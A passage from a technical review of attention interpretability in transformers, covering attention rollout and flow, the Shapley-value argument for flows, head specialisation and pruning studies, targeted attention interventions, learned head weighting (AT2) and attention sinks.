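Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, uses the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a connection. A standard algorithm then finds the largest amount that could flow between each word and the chosen position without exceeding any capacity.

A path can carry only as much as the connection with the least capacity. In the two-token example, token 1 can send 0.1 through position 1 and 0.25 through position 2, for a total of 0.35. Token 2 can send 0.75. These flows add up to 1.10, so they aren't shares of a whole. A token's flow is never lower than its rollout share, because the amount rollout assigns to each connection always fits within that connection's capacity.

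Flow takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *AtMan* rejects flow because it takes too much computation for large language models, and Neely and colleagues had to leave out IMDB reviews when they tested flow.

To evaluate both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a transformer with six layers of eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between these changes and the scores at the special token that the classifier reads, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

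| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, tracing the weights back to the input raised the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7. But the raw weights of layer 1 already had a correlation of 0.69. This fits the algebra, since layer 1 is the only layer whose weights apply directly to words.

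The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 within layer 1 shows that these correlations can change a lot when one token changes rank. In that layer, rollout differs from the raw weights only in the residual correction, which moves the special token up the ranking and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. In a ten-token text, moving one token from the bottom to the top of a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.45.

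The advantage nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a pre-trained model. On 100 film-review sentences, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout and flow therefore fix part of the mixing problem in a small model trained on one grammatical task, but there is little sign that they do so in larger models.

Abnar and Zuidema suggested replacing the raw weights with effective attention. Attention flow would then need some adjustment, because effective attention can have negative values, which can't be used as capacities.

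### Flows as Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical argument for flow. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are tokens. If v(S) is the payoff that a set of tokens S achieves, token i's Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_R) \right]$$

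where R runs over all n! orders in which the tokens could join, and P_R is the set of tokens that join before i. It is the average amount by which the token's arrival raises the payoff. Shapley values have properties that one would want in an explanation. For instance, a token that never changes the payoff gets zero, and two tokens that always change it by the same amount get equal values.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flows are Shapley values under three conditions: all the tokens are in the same layer, the payoff is the total flow through the network, and the algorithm computes the flow only once, for the full network. Removing a token then lowers the total by exactly that token's flow, regardless of which other tokens are present. They also argue that raw weights and rollout can't be Shapley values, except in trivial cases.

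Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in later layers. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone delivers 0.5, and so do both together. If the payoff is the most the network could carry, each token's Shapley value is 0.25. But the algorithm may well send 0.5 from one token and nothing from the other, since the total is the same, and so give equivalent tokens unequal scores.

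Computing the flow only once avoids a contradiction, but it leaves the theorem with little content. The payoff of a set of tokens is then the sum of numbers fixed in advance, and any list of numbers is the set of Shapley values for a payoff that sums them. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate flow for each token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows, and they acknowledge that this makes the result trivial. Raw weights would also be Shapley values if the payoff were defined as their sum. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out raw weights by assuming that a missing token's weight passes to the other tokens, but they don't apply this rule to flow.

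Even a stronger theorem would concern how much attention could flow through the network, not how much the prediction depends on a word. Neely and colleagues compared attention flow with Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two methods that approximate Shapley values for the model's actual output. On four datasets, Kendall's τ ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. Agreement can be this low because different payoffs produce different Shapley values, so calling a score a Shapley value guarantees little about what it measures.

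### Gates, sentence pairs and translation

One can also argue that self-attention makes the weights more informative. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth et al., 2019) argues that the 2019 experiments cast doubt on attention because they mostly classified single texts. In such a classifier, the score of word j depends only on its own encoder vector and some learned constants, so the attention layer acts as a gate that scales each vector. This description no longer fits when the score also depends on a second text or on the state of a translation. The paper concludes that weights reflect a model's reasoning only in tasks with this added dependence.

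A gate's weights can still be informative. The classifier that read "a dull film" is a gate, and its largest weight was on the word with by far the largest effect. Gates can also matter to performance, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's diabetes classifier, which also read single texts, did clearly worse with equal weights. Part of BERT also fits the definition, because its special starting token has the same query in layer 1 for every text.

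The stronger part of the argument is experimental. Vashishth and colleagues replaced the weights of recurrent models with equal ones, either throughout training and testing or only in testing, and also shuffled the learned weights in testing. The results for additive scoring include:

| Task | Dataset | Score with learned weights | Equal in training and testing | Equal in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
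|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single text | IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Single text | AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Two texts | SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Two texts | CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation | Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translation | News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

(The translation scores are BLEU and the others are accuracy in per cent.)

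The SNLI result looks decisive because of how the model is built. The classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects only the weights. Making the weights equal therefore hides the second sentence completely, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would achieve.

Neely and colleagues also trained a BiLSTM on SNLI, but their classifier receives a weighted sum of each sentence. Its accuracy was 80.7% with learned weights and 80.4% with equal ones. On the same task, then, replacing the learned weights can lower accuracy by 42 points or hardly at all, depending on whether information from the second sentence can reach the classifier another way.

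Translation is better evidence. Equal weights still give the model information from the whole source sentence, but as the same average for every word it writes. The Multi30k model lost a third of its score even when trained with equal weights, so it evidently needs to select different source words for different output words.

To test self-attention, Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, first in one layer and then in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including tasks with single texts. In the translation model, shuffling the first decoder layer and the layers that attend to the source sentence hurt performance most.

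These tests probably overstate how much the models depend on their attention weights, because the shuffling happened only after training. On IMDB, equal weights lowered the recurrent model's score by 6.3 points when they were introduced only in testing, but by 0.8 points when the model had been trained with them. In a stack of layers, each shuffled layer also passes the next layer vectors unlike those it received in training.

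### From needing the weights to explaining with them

Attention weights may not explain a model's decision even when the decision depends on them. Suppose three words have values of 0, 1 and −1, their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a positive weighted sum means a positive review. The sum is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the model classifies the review as positive. With equal weights, the sum would be zero, which favors neither class. Shuffling the weights at random would reverse the decision half the time, because the sign depends only on which of the last two words has the larger weight. The decision therefore depends on the weights, but the word with the largest weight contributes nothing to the sum.

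Shuffling tests whether the prediction depends on the weights as a whole. But people read a heat map as showing how much each word matters, and checking that requires changing one word or one weight at a time. Vashishth and colleagues compared removing the largest weight with removing a random one, and found a substantial effect in the two-text and translation models. This comparison is more relevant than shuffling, although in the two-text models any change to the weights also disturbs the only route for information from the second text.

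Neely and colleagues also argue that equal accuracy without learned attention weights doesn't prove that the original BiLSTM didn't use them, because a BiLSTM without them may solve the task differently.

Their results can be used to check roughly whether attention weights are better explanations where models need them more. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost with equal weights, and the average τ between attention and five saliency methods. For DistilBERT, "attention" means attention rollout.

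| Dataset | BiLSTM: accuracy lost | BiLSTM: τ | DistilBERT: accuracy lost | DistilBERT: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (single text) | −0.2 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 (single text) | 0.3 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Quora (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 0.3 | 0.27 | 10.1 | 0.17 |
| MNLI (two texts) | 0.8 | 0.24 | 18.0 | 0.22 |

Vashishth and colleagues were right that self-attention matters more to DistilBERT than attention does to the BiLSTM, especially when the model has to compare two texts. But the weights don't agree better with the saliency methods as a result. On SNLI, DistilBERT loses 10.1 points of accuracy without its learned weights and the BiLSTM loses only 0.3, yet agreement is lower in DistilBERT. Within DistilBERT, agreement rises with the accuracy lost on four of the five datasets, but only to 0.22. The saliency methods hardly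 agree with one another for DistilBERT, so low agreement isn't evidence that its weights are wrong, but it also doesn't support the claim that self-attention makes weights better explanations.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people judged them relevant in 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of artificial question-answering examples. These judgements measure plausibility, not faithfulness. With shuffled weights, the IMDB model was still right in 84% of cases, while the question-answering model was right in only 24%. The question reached the question-answering model only through the weights, as the second sentence did on SNLI, so much of the fall in accuracy is again due to the model's architecture.

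Neither study isolates the effect of self-attention, because the scoring function and the number of heads change along with it. Some of DistilBERT's drop in accuracy with equal weights may also come from disrupting what it learned in pre-training. Neely and colleagues also used rollout for one model and raw weights for the other, so the difference in τ reflects the method as well as the architecture.

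## What single heads do, and whether the head is the right unit

Having several heads per layer makes it hard to give a token a single weight, but it might make attention easier to read. If each head had one job, such as linking verbs to their objects, a heat map of that head would have a clear meaning. In 2019, several groups looked for such heads in transformers.

Their results bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: what a head attends to, whether the model depends on that head, and whether a particular token mattered for a particular output. Researchers can read the answer to the first directly from the head's weights, but they can answer the second only by removing or altering the head. Most readers of a heat map want to know the third, which neither a clear attention pattern nor proof that the head is indispensable can settle.

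### Heads that follow grammar and position

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested how well each of BERT's 144 heads picks out grammatical relations. For each word in newspaper sentences with annotated grammar, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess at its grammatical partner. Position alone makes some relations easy to guess, so they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

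| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| all relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Nobody trained BERT to find direct objects, so 86.8% accuracy is striking. But each head's accuracy needs to be compared with the rule's, because the best head for noun modifiers scores nearly as high as some of the others yet does no better than always picking the next word. No single head does well on grammar as a whole.

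Even heads with a clear function perform it only for some words. When the head for direct objects processes a word that isn't a noun, for example, it mostly attends to the separator token. The label "direct-object head" therefore describes only some of the rows in its heat map.

Clark and colleagues then combined the heads by training a small parser whose only inputs were the attention weights, with a learned coefficient for each head in each direction. It found the right grammatical partner for 61% of words. Letting the coefficients depend on the two words involved raised this to 77%, while the same parser reached only 30% on a BERT with mostly random parameters. BERT's heads together evidently contain much more grammatical information than the best single head.

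Clark and colleagues say they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. They would count a head that tracks a grammatical relation as a finding even if the model didn't always use that head in a later task.

In translation, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found similar heads and also estimated how much each one contributed. Their models had 48 heads in the encoder. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the predicted word and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the parts that produced it. In each layer a few heads received much more of the score than the rest, and most of these had one of three roles:

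- Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads beat the best fixed-distance rule for some grammatical relation by at least 10%.
- One head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66% of sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

Heads with large maximum weights generally contributed more, but the rare-word head was the most important in its layer even though its maximum weight was low on average.

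These roles depend on the training data. In English-to-Russian models, the best head for linking a verb to its subject attended to the correct word 77% of the time when trained on subtitles and 45% when trained on the WMT translation dataset. Voita and colleagues suspect that this relation was more useful in the subtitles because about half of the grammatical subjects there are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT.

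The roles of heads can also depend on chance. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, trained the same news summariser twice from different random starting points. One model developed a head that focused on locations. The other had no such head, but two of its heads gave a lot of weight to verbs. A researcher therefore has to identify the roles again for every trained model.

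The specialisation was also weaker than the pictures suggested. On one article, a head that had seemed to pick out names failed to do so. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, found that the heads most focused on names put about 30% of their weight on them. Names made up 10% of the text, so these heads did favour names, but most of their weight still went to other words.

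### How many heads a model can lose

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the output of one head at a time in a trained English-to-French transformer. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score when removed, and for four of those eight, removal improved the score. In the summariser, Baan and colleagues found only one head whose removal significantly changed ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human summaries, and the model had been specifically trained to use that head for copying words.

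Michel and colleagues also reduced whole layers to their single best head, one layer at a time. BERT's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point each time. In the translation model, reducing most layers also did little harm, but reducing the last layer of decoder attention to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, from about 36.

Removing many heads from all over the model is a harder test. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each one and removed them in that order, without any further training. Voita and colleagues instead let the model adapt. They multiplied the output of head h by a gate g_h between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

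$$\text{loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

During training the gates are random, and P is the probability that a gate is not fully closed. A larger λ makes the model close more gates. Each gate ended up almost completely open or closed, so the heads with closed gates could be deleted. Baan and colleagues used the same method.

| Study and model | Heads removed | Further training | Cost |
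|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues, translation | 20% of all heads | no | not noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues, BERT | 40% of all heads | no | not noticeable |
| Voita and colleagues, encoder only | 38 of 48 | yes | 0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues, encoder and decoder | 86 of 144 | yes | 0.24 BLEU |
| Baan and colleagues, summarisation | 34 of 64 | yes | 0.09 ROUGE-1 |

In Michel and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped sharply beyond the limits in the table. So most heads are redundant when only one is removed or when the model can be retrained to compensate, but not when a trained model loses most of its heads at once without retraining.

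The retraining also changes what the heads do. With 17 of the 48 encoder heads left, Voita and colleagues still found every role they had identified. With fewer, some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads also began to track grammar. Heads with clear roles were pruned last, which is the best evidence in this early work that the model depends on these roles. The pruned summariser kept all its positional heads, which made up nearly half of those remaining. As Baan and colleagues point out, attending to the next word is easy to describe but has no particular meaning for summarising an article.

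Pruning a model to a small number of heads apparently works better than training it with that number from the start. Voita and colleagues pruned one model to 26 heads in total and trained another from scratch with the same 26. The pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the one trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 29.6 for the full model. Extra heads may therefore help a model learn even if it can later do without them.

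### Why removing one head can mislead

A head can affect an output even when the model would perform well without it. Baan and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the fact that heads can be removed without harm as a strong sign that heads should not be used for transparency.

Suppose two heads each add 2 to a score, everything else subtracts 1, and a positive score means "yes". The full model scores 3. Removing just one head lowers the score to 1, which is still "yes", but removing both lowers it to −1. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore make each look unnecessary, even though the model needs at least one of them to answer "yes".

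In this example the second head does nothing new when the first disappears. In a stack of layers it might, because heads in later layers receive different vectors after the removal. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of such experiments, describe backup heads that become active only when another head is missing. They credit this finding to Voita and colleagues, but Voita's heads took over new functions during further training, which is a different process. (The review also states that positional heads turned out to be among the least important in that study. The study itself reports the reverse.)

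Removing a head has the same drawback as deleting a word. It can give later layers input unlike anything they normally receive, as Kadem and Zheng note. Replacing the head's output with its average over many texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it for unusual texts.

Average scores can also hide effects. The two summarisers had almost identical ROUGE-1 scores, 38.76 and 38.81, but on individual articles their scores differed by eight points on average. A head whose removal leaves the average unchanged could still matter a great deal for some summaries, and someone reading a heat map is usually interested in one summary.

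Despite these problems, changing a head helps to show whether it drives the output, opposes it or produces something that later layers don't use, which a heat map of its weights can't show. Interventions also give some practical control over the model. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025) in which reversing the sign of colour-related heads made an image-captioning model leave colours out of its descriptions, and suppressing another set of heads reduced toxic text.

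### Changing where a head attends

Removing a head removes everything it does, so the result can't show which of its targets was important. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, use a more specific intervention that forces a head to give a chosen share of its weight to chosen tokens. If T is the set of chosen tokens, C the desired share, and R the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores, they set the score of each token in T to

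$$e_j = \log\left(\frac{C}{1-C} \cdot \frac{R}{|T|}\right)$$

The exponentials of the chosen tokens then add up to CR/(1 − C). Dividing this by the new total, CR/(1 − C) + R, gives C. The other tokens keep their proportions to one another and share the remaining 1 − C.

Maka and colleagues applied this to translations that depend on earlier sentences. The English "it", for instance, becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German depending on the noun it refers to. The model compares translations that differ only in that one word, and it is correct if it gives the highest probability to the right one. This lets the researchers separate three senses in which a head can have a function:

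1. The head attends to the relevant token, which its average weight shows.
2. The model needs the head to attend there, which shows up as a loss of accuracy when C is 0.01.
3. More attention there would help, which shows up as a gain in accuracy when C is 0.99.

Running every combination of head and target takes thousands of evaluations, even for the small language model EuroLLM 1.7B. Maka and colleagues therefore compute how the model's error would change with each attention weight, average this gradient over many examples, and run the intervention only on the 3% of combinations with the most promising gradients. This cuts the computation by more than 96%, which allowed them to cover four models and four target languages. The gradients are a useful but imperfect filter, with an average precision between 0.45 and 0.68 (1 is perfect) in picking out the combinations that improved accuracy.

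Average weight was a poor guide to the other two senses. In EuroLLM 1.7B, one head in layer 14 gives a lot of weight to the source pronoun just before the model generates the translated pronoun. Maka and colleagues varied that weight from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy never changed significantly. A head in layer 24 behaved the same way for a different kind of ambiguity. They suspect that other heads supply the same information, and point to a head in layer 15 with a similar target. They changed one head at a time, so this is the same situation as the two heads that each add 2.

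Other heads had room to improve. With one sentence of context, the model chose the right German pronoun 83.14% of the time. Forcing the attention weight to 0.99 for any of four selected combinations of head and target raised this by 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points. Because a trained head might not produce such a weight on its own, Maka and colleagues also retrained the query and key matrices of those heads to attend to the same targets. This kept 1.0 to 2.7 points of the gain, so the models could learn at least part of what the intervention imposed.

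The same experiment weakens the case that heads are redundant. Retraining the heads made pronoun translation more accurate, yet BLEU fell slightly, from 21.41 to between 20.90 and 21.39. Only a few words per text depend on context, so they barely affect BLEU. The 2019 pruning studies of translation used BLEU to measure the effect of removing heads, so they could easily have missed the harm from removing one that handled such words.

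These results don't explain individual translations. For individual examples, the gradients were erratic and even changed sign as the researchers varied the weight. They became well behaved only when averaged over a dataset. Maka and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to identify important parts of a model rather than of an input.

### Several jobs in one head, and one job in several heads

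The evidence is against a one-to-one match between attention heads and jobs. Voita and colleagues found several heads for the same grammatical relation, and Clark and colleagues nearly doubled the accuracy of the best single head by combining all the heads. Kadem and Zheng also cite work by Janiak and colleagues (2023) on a head in a four-layer transformer that serves different functions in different contexts.

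In each of the four translation models, Maka and colleagues found at least one "general-purpose" head that improved accuracy with several targets, in several languages and for different kinds of ambiguity. Such a head may still have only one function, such as passing on grammatical gender, and use information from several sources to do it, because its value and output matrices are the same whichever token it attends to. Maka and colleagues also suggest that what these heads add has a common component. A head's attention could therefore look scattered in a heat map even if its output is fairly uniform.

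They also tried a puzzle about names. In "Then B and A went to the house. B gave a drink to", the correct continuation is A. The largest improvement came from forcing one head to attend to B, the wrong name, which widened the gap between the two names' scores by more than 57%. The paper doesn't explain this, but the head may lower the score of whatever name it attends to, like the heads in GPT-2 small that attended to "Google" and favoured "Apple". If so, a catalogue based on where heads attend would list this head under B, even though it helps the model choose A.

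Two theoretical studies suggest why a head may or may not correspond to a single job. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the relevant signal has a known number of hidden features. Training with two modified versions of softmax produced strongly specialised heads, and the researchers could remove all but about one head per feature without much loss. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) analyses a layer that has to represent many relations in a limited number of key dimensions. The relations are superposed, meaning that they share dimensions and interfere with one another. Dividing the dimensions among several heads reduces the interference, but a head with too few dimensions can no longer represent its relations. On this account, a head has limited capacity and need not represent exactly one relation.

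If heads are the wrong unit, one can divide their computation differently. Suppose the vector at position i is a sum of features f_a with strengths s_a, where a feature is a direction that represents some property, such as being a verb. Let the vector at position j be a sum of features f_b with strengths t_b. The score is a product of the two vectors, so it splits exactly into one term for each pair of features:

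$$e_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b s_a \, t_b \, \left(f_a W^Q_h\right) \cdot \left(f_b W^K_h\right)$$

Say that a head gives one token a score of 4, of which 3 comes from a grammatical pair of features and 1 from a pair that matches names. Two other tokens have scores of 0. The weight on the first token depends on which pairs are present:

| Pairs present | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
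| both | 4 | 0.96 |
| grammar only | 3 | 0.91 |
| names only | 1 | 0.58 |
| neither | 0 | 0.33 |

Removing the grammatical pair lowers the weight by 0.39 and removing the other pair lowers it by 0.06, but removing both lowers it by 0.63. The score is the sum of contributions from the two jobs, but softmax turns sums into products, so the weight can't be divided the same way. A heat map shows the weight, so it can't be split into a map for grammar and a map for names that add up to the original.

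The output can also be divided across heads. If one head adds (1, 1) to a layer's output and another adds (1, −1), the layer adds (2, 0). Suppose the first coordinate is the behaviour of interest. Each head also writes to the second coordinate, but these contributions cancel. Removing either head would halve the behaviour and leave the other head's contribution to the second coordinate uncancelled. Here the natural unit is a direction in the output to which both heads contribute.

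Dividing an attention score by features is only as good as the features used, and a different set would divide the same score differently. A head's matrices are already in the model, whereas someone has to find the features. That is one reason to keep using heads, even if the divisions between them are somewhat arbitrary.

### Learning how far to trust each head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head from experiments that hide parts of the prompt. It doesn't require each head to have a clearly defined function. Clark and colleagues' parser took much the same approach to grammar, but learned from annotated sentences.

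AT2 directly tests uniform averaging because its coefficients all start equal, which gives the plain average over heads and layers. If that average were the best combination, training should leave the coefficients equal.

In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they are spread more evenly. Phi-3.5-mini is also the model for which the plain average did badly, perhaps because the average gives equal influence to many layers whose weights carry little information about the answer. This would help to explain why earlier work found plain averages accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. Researchers can't tell in advance whether a plain average will be accurate for their model.

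The tests in which AT2 beat the plain average used 400 examples from each of several datasets, covering news summaries, questions about documents, and step-by-step reasoning written out before the answer. Coefficients learned on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task being tested, and coefficients learned by hiding single tokens also worked for whole sentences. So the usefulness of a head's weights seems to be a fairly stable property of the model, at least across tasks of this kind.

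Most of AT2's computation goes into learning the coefficients. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one ordinary run of Llama-3.1-8B and an eighth of the time of the backward pass that a gradient requires, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a separate model to each answer takes at least 32 extra runs per answer to reach similar accuracy.

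Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to select passages on HotpotQA, where each question comes with two relevant passages and several distracting ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again. Its answers improved, and by more than when they chose passages with the plain average or with a model fitted to 32 runs. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the measure that AT2 was trained to predict, though it rewards scores for finding relevant passages as well as influential ones.

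AT2 uses only the attention weights that lead directly from the answer to the prompt, and leaves out the influence of words that reach the answer through other positions. Since information mixes between positions, its results are better than expected. Either the direct routes carry most of the influence in these tasks, or the heads with large coefficients tend to attend to the same tokens that matter indirectly. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

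AT2 gives each head the same coefficient for every token in every text, which probably makes it less accurate than it could be. In Clark and colleagues' parser, letting each head's coefficient depend on the words involved raised accuracy from 61% to 77%, because a head for determiners is useful only when there is a determiner.

The coefficients also do not measure how much a model depends on each head. If two heads always have the same attention weights, coefficients of 1 and 0 give exactly the same token scores as 0.5 and 0.5, whatever the two heads add to the output. A head with a coefficient of zero may therefore be essential, and removing one with a large coefficient may have no effect on the model's answers.

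## Attention sinks and newer attention designs

BERT's direct-object head puts most of its weight on a separator token when the current word isn't a noun. Large language models do something similar on a far larger scale, usually with the first token of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads. That token is commonly a beginning-of-text marker. It is the same in every text, and the left-to-right mask keeps later words from affecting its vector, so it contains no information about what the text says.

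Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on very long texts while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens stored. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

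A token without content can be indispensable because softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and two other tokens 0.06 and 0.04. If the first token is removed, softmax rescales the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and a head that contributed little now adds ten times as much of those two tokens. Setting the first token's value vector to zero instead leaves their weights at 0.06 and 0.04.

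### Parking unused weight

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the rule that attention weights sum to one. Even when no token is useful to a head, its weight must go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. Clark and colleagues, and Brunner and colleagues, had already described similar behaviour in BERT as a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing.

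For this to work, the sink's value vector has to be short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive how short. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε and produces an output of length at most δ. The other tokens can add a vector of length at most εV, where V is the length of the longest value vector, so

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

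If the sink's weight is 0.95, the output's length is at most 0.05, and no other value vector is longer than 2, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.16.

Consistent with this account, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has much shorter keys and values than other tokens. It still gets a high score because its key points in much the same direction as the queries. The key therefore acts like a constant bonus for the first position, so a large weight there doesn't indicate a match in content.

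In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. Here, the weight on the marker shows that the head is switched off.

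*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim, based on tasks that depend on a trigger, that a softmax model needs a sink to carry out certain computations. This would mean that better training couldn't remove sinks from models that perform these computations.

### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn to keep so many heads idle because putting weight on the sink slows the mixing of positions in stacked layers. If every layer averages the tokens' vectors, the vectors become increasingly alike until the model can't tell the tokens apart. They derive a limit on how strongly one token can affect another. The limit adds up products of weights along paths through the layers, much as attention rollout does. If each position gives the sink 0.9 in every head, the other tokens share only 0.1, so a path that needs two transfers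 to carry a word's information to its destination has a product of at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and both predictions held. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text but with different context lengths. Sinks hardly formed with contexts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads that gave the beginning marker an average weight of at least 0.8 rose from 46% with 8 billion parameters to 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.

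Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they left out the beginning marker. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained only on texts with a marker may behave badly without one for other reasons. In their own training runs, removing a marker that had always been present eliminated the sink but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without any marker still formed sinks on whatever token came first, in about 65% of heads by a looser threshold of 0.3, which is better evidence that something in the training favours sinks.

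The two accounts are compatible because a head that puts its weight on a sink token also mixes less information between tokens. One account describes what a head does at a single position, and the other explains why reduced mixing across many heads might help a deep model.

### Active suppression

Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that the sink's value vector is not neutral. In their regressions on Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained about 8% of the variance in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for later tokens. The cosine between the first token's value vector and the layer's output explained 52%, and that cosine multiplied by relative length explained 73%. We can therefore infer very little about what the first token adds from its attention weight, and less than we can for later tokens.

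The first token's value vector also points in an unusual direction. Other tokens' value vectors tend to point slightly the same way, with a cosine of about 0.2 between them, while the first token's points slightly against them, with a cosine of about −0.2. Softmax gives every irrelevant token a little weight, and because those tokens' vectors tend to align, their small contributions add up. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the first token's vector cancels this unwanted effect.

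Suppose the values are one-dimensional, the sink has a value of −0.25, and the other tokens have an average value of 1 but none is relevant to the head. With a weight of 0.8 on the sink, the head's output is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0. If the sink's value were 0, the output would be 0.2. With all the weight on the sink, the output would be −0.25, so the output is closest to zero when the sink's weight is below 1.

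Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the vector matters by shrinking it step by step in layers 2 to 30, while each altered layer still computed its attention weights from the model's own scores. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero, which is hard to explain if the sink is only a place to put unused weight. But later layers may have learned to rely on a constant vector for some other purpose, so the result doesn't establish that the vector helps by opposing the others. A more specific test would replace it with a vector of the same length at right angles to the others.

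Their other piece of evidence is that the length of a head's output reaches its minimum when the sink's weight is well below one. They model this length as

$$\lVert o \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2 \kappa^2}$$

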